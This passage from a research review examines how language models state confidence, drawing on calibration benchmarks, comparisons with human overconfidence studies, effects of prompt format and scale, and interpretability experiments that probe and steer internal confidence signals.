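The coefficient is $1 - s$. It is 0 if confidence falls point for point as difficulty rises, and 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. The starting level $c_0$ drops out, so the coefficient measures only how flat the stated confidence is. The real models did not always pick the best age, but they came close. Ten of the eleven had an average success probability between 53.0% and 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for a perfect guesser.

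| Model | Type | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Hard–easy coefficient | Answers that clearly used the life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0% |
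| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% |

These coefficients imply that if the best possible chance of success falls by 80 points, DeepSeek-R1 lowers its stated confidence by about 76 points, o3 by about 65, GPT-4o by about 32 and Claude Haiku 3 by about a third of a point. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8%, well below the 95% or more typical of saturated models, so a model's confidence can be nearly constant without being at the top of the scale. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was almost as constant, with an average of 59.9%.

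The reasoning models did much better, with an average coefficient of 0.168 against 0.732 for the chat models. Their stated confidence also had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. But some of them may have memorized the answers. Michael and colleagues had another model check every response for signs that the model answering had memorized the figures in the life tables, and the last column of the table gives the share with clear signs. Only 35 to 45 answers each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed no such signs. On those answers, o3's coefficient rose to 0.412, while the other two models' coefficients hardly changed.

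Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can respond to difficulty without the tables. Its coefficient was 0.177 on the 692 answers that showed no sign of using them. Asking for written reasoning does not explain the difference between the groups either, because the LifeEval prompt asked every model for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had about the same coefficient as o3, though it too seems to have used the tables in about a third of its answers.

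LifeEval is also unusual because the question itself reveals the difficulty. A guess is obviously more likely to be right within 20 years than within 1, and working out how much more likely is a problem in population statistics. Most questions give no such clue, so a model has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. A model that can do one of these tasks may not be able to do the other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 41.9% of the logic puzzles right and was overconfident by 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence in the ready-made answers, but only 52.1% of them were true.

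Models can also misjudge how difficult a question is. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but on average the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. A difficulty rating is different from stated confidence, but a model that mistakes a harder problem for an easier one has no basis for lowering its confidence.

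### People and models side by side

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with results that Moore and Healy published for people in 2008. The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. Their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did, and Llama's and Claude's barely changed. When asked for an answer and a confidence figure, Claude got 89.7% of the high school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.3 points. On expert physics it got 28.9% right, with an ECE of 55.6 points. The comparison with people is only approximate because the original questions were unavailable and the models answered different ones.

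People and models differ more clearly when they are asked to estimate how many questions they got right. Merkle notes that in the experiments by Gigerenzer and his co-authors, people did this fairly well on tests of varying difficulty, even though their confidence in single answers was poorly calibrated. Xu and colleagues asked the models to answer ten questions and then estimate how many were right. On expert physics, Claude's accuracy was 24.4% and its ECE was 65.0 points, which is consistent with an estimate of about nine out of ten.

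The models did better when they estimated, without answering the ten questions, how many they could get right. Claude's ECE on expert physics fell to 16.7 points, but on college biology it rose from 7.9 to 17.1 because the model was underconfident on questions it mostly got right. Role prompts also changed stated confidence, even in models that barely changed it for harder questions. Xu and colleagues found that the same models stated more confidence when told to play an expert and less when told to play a layman, with similar accuracy in both roles.

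In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same kind of test. A program generated the yes-or-no reasoning questions, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People recruited online got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right, so they were 4 points overconfident. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people but far more overconfident. Across the five models, overconfidence ranged from about 20 points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. All five had about the same average confidence, although their accuracy differed widely.

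When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 at that level. But people's most common report was 50%, which made up nearly 35% of their answers, and they were right on 54% of those. The models seldom reported confidence that low. People and the models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between people's average confidence in a question and the models' was only 0.082, and it should have been much higher if the models had copied people's sense of which questions are hard.

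Sun and colleagues' results also help test whether noise could explain the models' overconfidence. Noise adds changes in confidence that are unrelated to accuracy, so a 10-point drop in confidence should go with a drop in accuracy of less than 10 points. People's accuracy fell by about 5 points, which fits this pattern and agrees with Lichtenstein and colleagues' conclusion that people act as if they could make finer distinctions in their uncertainty than they can. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points, as happens when large differences in the chance of being right are expressed as small differences in stated confidence. Random error alone would not produce such a large drop.

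GPT-4o's figures suggest that its stated confidence changes by about 0.4 points for each one-point change in its chance of being right. The LifeEval estimate is almost the same, at 0.396 points (1 minus the coefficient of 0.604). The match may be a coincidence, because the two tests have little in common.

The human results can be put on roughly the same scale. In the 95 sets of results with selected questions, the slope of −0.72 corresponds to a hard–easy coefficient of 0.72. For the random questions from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, the coefficient is 0.42 after they removed the error from having accuracy on both axes. GPT-4o falls between those values, so on this measure it responds to difficulty about as weakly as people do. Small differences between people and models mean little, because the human tests used a scale that started at 50% and people's measured overconfidence also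 depends on the form of the question. But Claude Haiku 3 (0.996) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.941) are well outside the human range.

Rescaling could enlarge GPT-4o's small drops in stated confidence to a more realistic size. It would not help with Claude Haiku 3's confidence on LifeEval, which was almost unrelated to difficulty.

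## How the way of asking changes the confidence reported

In most research on the hard–easy effect, people chose between two answers and rated their confidence in the choice. The same knowledge can look much worse when tested with another kind of question, an effect psychologists call format dependence. This effect matters for saturation because most measurements of saturation also use a single format, a request for a number from 0 to 100.

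### Choices and ranges in people

A researcher can ask which of two cities is larger, or ask for a range that the participant is 90% sure contains a city's population. Nine in ten such ranges should contain the true figure. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) used both kinds of question in *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*. People were about 5 percentage points overconfident when they chose between two answers, but about 45 points overconfident when they gave 90% ranges, which contained the true figure less than half of the time. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported the same contrast that year in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*.

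In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman studied why people's ranges contain the true value less often than people expect. Part of the cause is noise, because if a person makes some ranges too wide and others too narrow, the narrow ones add more misses than the wide ones prevent. But the main cause was that ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the true value about 49% of the time. People did better when they were asked for the lower and upper ends separately.

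In *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) proposed that people accurately report what they remember but treat it as typical. Someone who doesn't know a city's population recalls a few similar cities. To judge whether the city has more than a million inhabitants, they can use the share of recalled cities that do. In a random sample, that share is right on average, however small the sample. To give a range, they use the spread of the recalled cities, which is usually too narrow because a small sample misses the extremes.

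The size of the shortfall is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a person recalls $n$ cities at random and gives the smallest and largest populations as the range. The city in question is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order of size, and it falls outside the range only if it takes the lowest or the highest. So

$$\Pr(\text{hit}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

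With four recalled cities, the range contains the true value 60% of the time, and the person would need nineteen to reach 90%. The account also predicts that overconfidence will shrink if the researcher supplies the range and asks how likely it is to contain the true value, because the person can again answer with a share of the recalled cities. Winman, Hansson and Juslin had tested this in 2004 and found that the overconfidence almost disappeared.

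### Asking models for ranges

When a researcher asks a model for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the model can't report 95% confidence in nearly every answer, because the researcher has already set the level. An overconfident model will instead give ranges that are too narrow, and several groups have found this.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Ranges that small commercial models gave with 99% confidence contained the correct answer 65% of the time on average. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven newer models to forecast 1,000 figures from later news, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, and let them search older articles. *Bayesian Elicitation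 with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 400 statistics that can be calculated from survey data but are rarely published, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious.

The last column of the table converts each result into the measure Soll and Klayman used. The conversion assumes that errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the range, so it is only a rough guide.

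| Source | Model | Level requested | Ranges that held the truth | Width as a share of the width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 54% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% | 42% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% | 36% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 76% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% | 70% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 53% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 29% |
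| | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20.0% | 13% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 6% |

*CausalDS* (2026), a test of models that analyse data, adds that 95% ranges for the size of causal effects fell short in every model.

The very low figures from Hobor and colleagues probably overstate the problem. Their example prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes the sampling error of a survey. For a survey of thousands of people, that error is only a few percentage points, so a model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow range however unsure it was. Some ranges were also too far from the true value. On questions about American health, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

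Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value about equally often whatever confidence level they requested. They suggest that a model uses only part of the range of values it considers possible and treats that part as the whole. If that part holds a share $\beta$ of the total probability, a range requested at level $p$ contains the true value with probability $p\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$, this gives 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% for requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, close to the measured 63%, 59% and 64%. The idea resembles the sampling account of human ranges. But these figures cannot confirm it, because a model that wrote the same range at every level would also be right equally often at each one.

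Epstein and colleagues also built ranges for GPT-4o-mini from its token probabilities over the possible powers of ten. These ranges contained the true value 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three confidence levels. The ranges the model wrote were therefore narrower than its token probabilities would support.

Newer models widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko found that the shortfall grew as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68.2% of the time, and naming 90% raised this to 75.3%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's figure from 65.4% to 72.6% but had no effect on GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

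Developers can repair the average with conformal prediction. They take questions with known answers, measure how far the truth $y$ lies outside each range from $L$ to $U$,

$$s = \max(L - y,\; y - U),$$

and find the value of $s$ that is large enough for, say, 99% of those questions. They then extend both ends of every new range by that amount. This brought the ranges in Epstein and colleagues' test close to the requested levels. Like the rescaling of stated numbers, it fixes the level without showing which ranges are the bad ones.

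The width of a range could in principle show how far off an estimate is likely to be. In Qin and Andriushchenko's data, every model gave wider ranges where its estimates were further off. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, so a small true value makes both look large, which accounts for part of the relationship.

Hobor and colleagues asked only for ranges, so their results can't show whether models have the human contrast between choices and ranges more strongly than people do. A proper test would ask one model about the same quantities in both ways. The life-expectancy test LifeEval comes closest to the experiment in which the researcher supplied the range, because it fixed the margin and asked for a probability. Four of its eleven models were well calibrated, but some of them had probably memorized the life tables, so the parallel with people is suggestive at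 best.

### The scale and its favourite numbers

Models use only a small part of a 0–100 scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that four early models answered only in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found much the same in six newer ones, which answered exam questions, school mathematics problems and TruthfulQA. Each model's three favourite numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 preferred 95, and the two Llama 4 models preferred 90. (Where these habits come from is a question about training data.)

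Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Their measure, meta-d′, takes the share $H$ of right answers with confidence above a cut-off such as 90%, and the share $F$ of wrong answers above it, and converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

It is 0 when right and wrong answers exceed the cut-off equally often, and it grows as confidence separates them better.

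All six models, and a seventh, older one, had a higher meta-d′ when they stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of the usual 0–100. The increases ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, from starting scores between 1.22 and 1.84. Calibration error (ECE) also fell, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose by 0.03 to 0.08. In research on people, d′ measures skill at the task itself, but Dai and Wang calculate it from stated confidence as well, so their ratio is harder to interpret.

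Moving the bottom of the scale did more harm than good. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models should have spread their answers over the new range, but the answers stayed near the top and meta-d′ fell for every model. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of responses were clearly outside the permitted range. The models seem to repeat habitual numbers such as 95 without adjusting them to the scale they are given.

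The exact figures deserve some caution. The paper's entropy values, which measure how spread out the responses are, are lower than its own percentages allow. It also reports that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of GSM8K, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 94.4% in Wang and colleagues' test. A fixed cut-off also treats the scales unequally, since only the top mark of a 0–5 scale lies above 90%, which may partly explain the coarsest scale's poor result.

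A coarser scale does not help with every kind of probability. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems whose correct probability can be calculated, and smaller response scales increased their errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and the wording, asking for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty", and found that larger models' stated confidence varied less across these versions.

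### Numbers, labels and the option to pass

If stated confidence measured one stable quantity, different ways of asking for it should at least rank the answers similarly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models rated each answer with a number from 0 to 100 and with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". They also chose whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

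The rank correlation was 0.126 between confidence numbers and confidence labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and that decision. The two correlations involving numbers were likely to be low because the numbers hardly varied. The low correlation between labels and the decision to answer more strongly suggests that different ways of asking give different results, since it doesn't involve the numbers.

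The scoring rule allows a sharper test. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ expects to score

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

by answering, which is better than passing whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet in the cases where the models had stated 90 or higher, they passed 26.8% of the time. The stated number was a poor guide to what the same model did when a wrong answer carried a penalty. These are small models from one family, and they may also have handled the scoring rule badly.

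### An answer that was not there

Cacioli also tested the seven small models with ten verbal confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and had predicted that this would fix the confidence ratings of at least two of them. But five models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, after scoring 59–76% with the numeric prompt. Qwen2.5 7B got 4 out of 521 right. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 65.2%, but only on the 30.7% of its responses that the program could use.

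The wording of the prompt is a likely explanation. The categorical version told the model to classify its confidence according to how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, with "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION". But this was the system prompt, which comes before the question, so there was no answer above it. Unlike the numeric version, it also did not begin by saying that the model was answering trivia questions. A model that followed the instruction literally would write only a category, and the grader would mark it wrong. The program could read at least 96% of the responses from the five models that collapsed, which fits this explanation.

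The same wording works when the model is rating an answer it has already given. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) first collected a model's answer, then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose from almost the same ten categories. Qwen2.5 7B gave usable ratings this way, with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used ten categories in the same way with four larger models. The ratings helped predict which questions each model would later decline to answer.

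Nobody seems to have run the decisive test, putting Cacioli's questions to the same seven models in two steps. Cacioli lists the number of categories, their names and the ban on reasoning as possible causes of the collapse, and the ban may well have contributed. The collapse is not evidence that verbal categories fail to lower the ceiling. Few of the categorical responses counted as ceiling responses, but a rating of a missing answer doesn't measure confidence.

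Gemma 3 27B allows a fairer comparison, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave it both formats in two steps on thousands of trivia questions. Categories brought its stated confidence slightly closer to its accuracy (an ECE of 0.12, against 0.16 with numbers) but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 with numbers).

### Making the speaker consider being wrong

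If people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports their answer, asking them for evidence against it should help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). In one experiment, people listed reasons for and against both possible answers before they chose, and their confidence became noticeably more accurate. In another, people chose first and then wrote one reason. Calibration improved when they wrote a reason against their choice, but not when they wrote one in favour of it.

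Telling a model to be careful has much less effect. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* compared the prompts "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT" and found almost no difference in stated confidence. In Xu and colleagues' test, assigning expert and layman roles did change stated confidence but hardly affected accuracy.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin developed a method closer to Koriat and colleagues' experiment, called DiNCo (distractor-normalized coherence). The model invents alternatives to its own answer and rates each of them separately. The method then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

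$$\hat{c}_0 = \frac{c_0}{c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k}.$$

Suppose the model states 95% confidence that Henry Feilden was an architect but, when asked separately, also states 90% for politician and 85% for clergyman. If only one of these can be right, the three numbers should total at most 100%. They total 270%, so the method divides 95 by 270 and gives a corrected confidence of 35%. If the model had given the alternatives 3% and 2%, the corrected confidence would have stayed at 95%. The method can therefore separate two answers that both received 95%, which rescaling a single number cannot do. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that the resulting scores are better calibrated and less bunched at the top. The method requires several extra calls to the model, and the final figure is calculated rather than stated by the model.

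DiNCo works only if the model agrees with false alternatives more readily when it doesn't know the answer. Kim and Kang replaced a model's answer with another one and let the model write only the probability. Stated confidence barely separated the correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. It also depended on which of two accepted spellings was used for the correct answer. This could limit DiNCo, because if a model gave every claim about the same confidence on every question, dividing by the total for three or four claims would turn a constant 95% into a constant 33% or 25%. Models also state more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found.

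Asking for several estimates in one response takes less computation. Vul and Pashler showed in 2008 that the average of two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than either guess. Jhang asked six model configurations for either one probability or five weighted ones, on tasks that produce well-known biases in people. These were probabilities of events and statements, not of the model's own answers being right. Of 45 effects predicted in advance, 11 appeared. Only one was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was harmful. After being told that an event had happened, one model gave less accurate probabilities for it.

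One of Jhang's examples suggests why the gain is so small. When asked for one estimate of how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher was a lorry driver and belonged to a birdwatching club, a model gave 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The extra estimates were spread around the original one and added no new evidence. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights in the average changed those measures by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights.

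### What a better question can change

Results for Qwen2.5 7B give a rough idea of how much the high stated confidence depends on the way of asking. With Cacioli's one-sentence request, the model stated at least 95% confidence in most of its answers, far above its accuracy. With another study's two-step prompt and ten confidence categories, its ECE was only 0.06, so most of the overconfidence was gone. But its AUROC of 0.65 was still within the range of 0.527 to 0.683 that Cacioli measured for seven models with the numeric prompt. The two studies did not match their questions or grading, so only the large difference in overconfidence deserves much weight.

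In the other comparisons, changing the scale or replacing numbers with categories also changes the level of confidence and which values the model reports most often, but improves discrimination only a little or not at all. Overconfidence also appears without the 0–100 scale, since models asked for a range instead of a confidence figure give ranges that are too narrow. DiNCo is the best candidate for a real improvement in discrimination, and it works by collecting several judgments about competing answers. With a single rating, most wrong answers get confidence similar to that of right ones, however the prompt is worded.

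## What the model registers internally and what it reports

A model that writes 95% after almost every answer may lack the internal information to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, the computation inside the network may look the same when it wrongly answers that Henry Feilden was an architect as when it recalls a true fact. The model would then need more knowledge or an outside check. Alternatively, the computation may differ, but the difference may get lost before the model writes the number. In that case, better reporting could help without any new facts.

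Researchers can look for this information in models whose internals they can inspect. For each token, the network has a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer updates. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to shift the output, for example toward higher stated confidence. A probe can show only that information is present, while patching and steering can show that the activations affect the output.

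### From the answer to the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. Their prompt put a line break between the model's earlier answer and the request to rate its confidence in one of ten categories. At each token, the model can use only that token and the ones before it, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the model reached the request.

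The researchers first tried steering the model's confidence rating. They took 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of them correct, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Steering at the line break had the largest effect in layers 21–25 of the network's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, had the largest effect in layers 30–35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

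The patching test replaced the answer's activations with averages from other answers, to remove the information about what the model had answered. The model's confidence rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of the rating, and restoring them at the last token recovered nearly all of it.

To test whether the line break holds more than the content of the answer, researchers copied its activations from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The opposite swap raised the rating, and swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect.

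Finally, they blocked connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9. Blocking the last token's connection to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking its connections to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to form a confidence signal as it processes the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating. This is probably not the only route, since blocking the line break had no effect with the longer prompt. There, the signal may also have passed through the many tokens in between.

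The stored signal contains information beyond token probability. Six measures of the answer's token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. In Cacioli's seven saturated models, token probability explained a median of only 6%, but stated confidence hardly varied in those models, so there was little variation to explain.

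Gemma 3 27B gave graded ratings that covered both ends of the scale, so these experiments apply to a model whose reporting partly works. On MMLU, where its ratings were mostly high, the swap produced only a statistically nonsignificant trend. But the main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B, one of Cacioli's saturated models. A model can therefore write nearly the same number every time with one prompt and draw on a graded internal signal with another.

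### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A stored confidence signal is useful only if it is related to whether the model is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They had the model answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked how likely it was to succeed, without solving the problem. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

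Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In a more convincing test, Miao and Ungar removed ten accuracy-predicting directions from the activations, and a probe could still predict stated confidence 96–99% as well as before. The model's stated confidence apparently depended little on the information about accuracy that the first probe had found.

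They call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and built a correction on this idea. A probe estimates the model's chance of success on each question, and steering then pushes the model to write that number. On mathematics problems, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that the activations contain useful information, but they don't show that the model could report it unaided, because the estimate comes from a probe that was trained on questions with known answers.

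These were base models, while saturation is a problem in instruction-tuned ones. Steering directions taken from the base models also lowered average stated confidence in their instruction-tuned versions, from 88.4% to 38.6% in Qwen and from 87.8% to 11.4% in Llama. Instruction-tuned models can therefore produce low confidence numbers, but this test did not measure whether wrong answers received lower numbers than correct ones.

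Estimating the chance of success before the model answers also can't distinguish correct attempts at a question from incorrect ones. If the model gets a question right in 70% of its attempts and always reports 70%, its correct and incorrect answers get the same number.

Miao and Ungar also argue that reasoning distorts confidence. When the prompt asked for both a confidence figure and a solution, the average activation differences for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. But the prompt asked for the confidence figure first, and Miao and Ungar recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the wording of the request is a likelier cause than the reasoning.

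### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that push stated confidence up. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. To measure the preference for high numbers, they took the scores $f_i$ that the output layer gives to six high numbers $H$ (from 70 to 99) and six low numbers $L$ (from 0 to 30):

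$$\text{preference} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i \in H} f_i - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i \in L} f_i .$$

They then replaced the model's wrong answers with the right ones and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the preference for high numbers, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. They traced the difference back through the network and found that 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of it. Cutting those connections removed 74–79% of the preference. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

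These components barely responded to whether the answer was true. In the Feilden example, the replacement for "architect" could be "politician" (right), "political leader" (also right), "priest" (wrong) or "board game" (absurd). Averaged over many questions, the preference fell by 8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68 for these four kinds of replacement. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components express confidence in whatever the model itself said. However, the way they chose the cases limits this conclusion. In other cases, where the right answer raised the preference, the ten most important components were entirely different, so the network may have other components that do respond to truth.

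To lower stated confidence, they steered the ten most important components while the model was producing its confidence number. For each case, the table shows the steering strength with the lowest ECE. They picked that strength using the same questions they tested it on, so the results make the steering look somewhat more effective than it is.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
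|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

Most of the gain from steering probably comes from lowering the average stated confidence. If Qwen had stated its overall accuracy on each dataset as its confidence in every answer, its Brier scores would have been about 0.14 on PopQA, 0.16 on NQOpen and 0.23 on MMLU. Steering did slightly better than this constant on PopQA, about the same on NQOpen and worse on MMLU. Platt scaling, which cannot improve the ranking of answers, reached a lower ECE than steering in all four cases where Zhao and colleagues compared them. They don't report AUROC,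 so it is unclear whether steering made stated confidence more useful for telling correct answers from errors.

### High confidence with no answer to judge

If stated confidence were a judgment of the answer, it should change when the answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities of each confidence rating. Most of the values were close to 0, on a measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. Any model that states nearly the same high confidence in every answer should produce low values, so this result partly restates the problem.

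In another of their tests, meaningless filler tokens replaced the answer, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still gave mostly high confidence ratings. These models can therefore report high confidence even when there is no answer to judge.

This seems to contradict the results for Gemma 3 27B, whose rating collapsed when it lost access to its answer. The two experiments removed the answer in different ways, but the models also differed, since Gemma 3 27B gave graded ratings and the smaller models mostly gave high ones. Smaller models may default to a high number, which larger models adjust after assessing the answer. Running the same test on both groups of models would help settle this.

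### Confidence as readiness to commit

Even when a model's confidence ratings vary, they may reflect its willingness to give an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

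One objection is that if a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that decision very well, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models without long reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. If stated confidence were just a rough estimate of correctness, the remainder would have been either noise, which predicts neither, or extra evidence, which predicts both. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poorer measure of the evidence for an answer.

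Kumaran found the same pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe could predict whether the model would withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, just after the model had answered and before it was given the option to withhold. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular.

Steering experiments show that internal confidence signals influence what models do. In an earlier study of Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that the model declined more questions when they suppressed its confidence signal and fewer when they boosted it. They also found that both stated confidence and token probability leave out some of the information in the model's activations.

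### How much better reporting could recover

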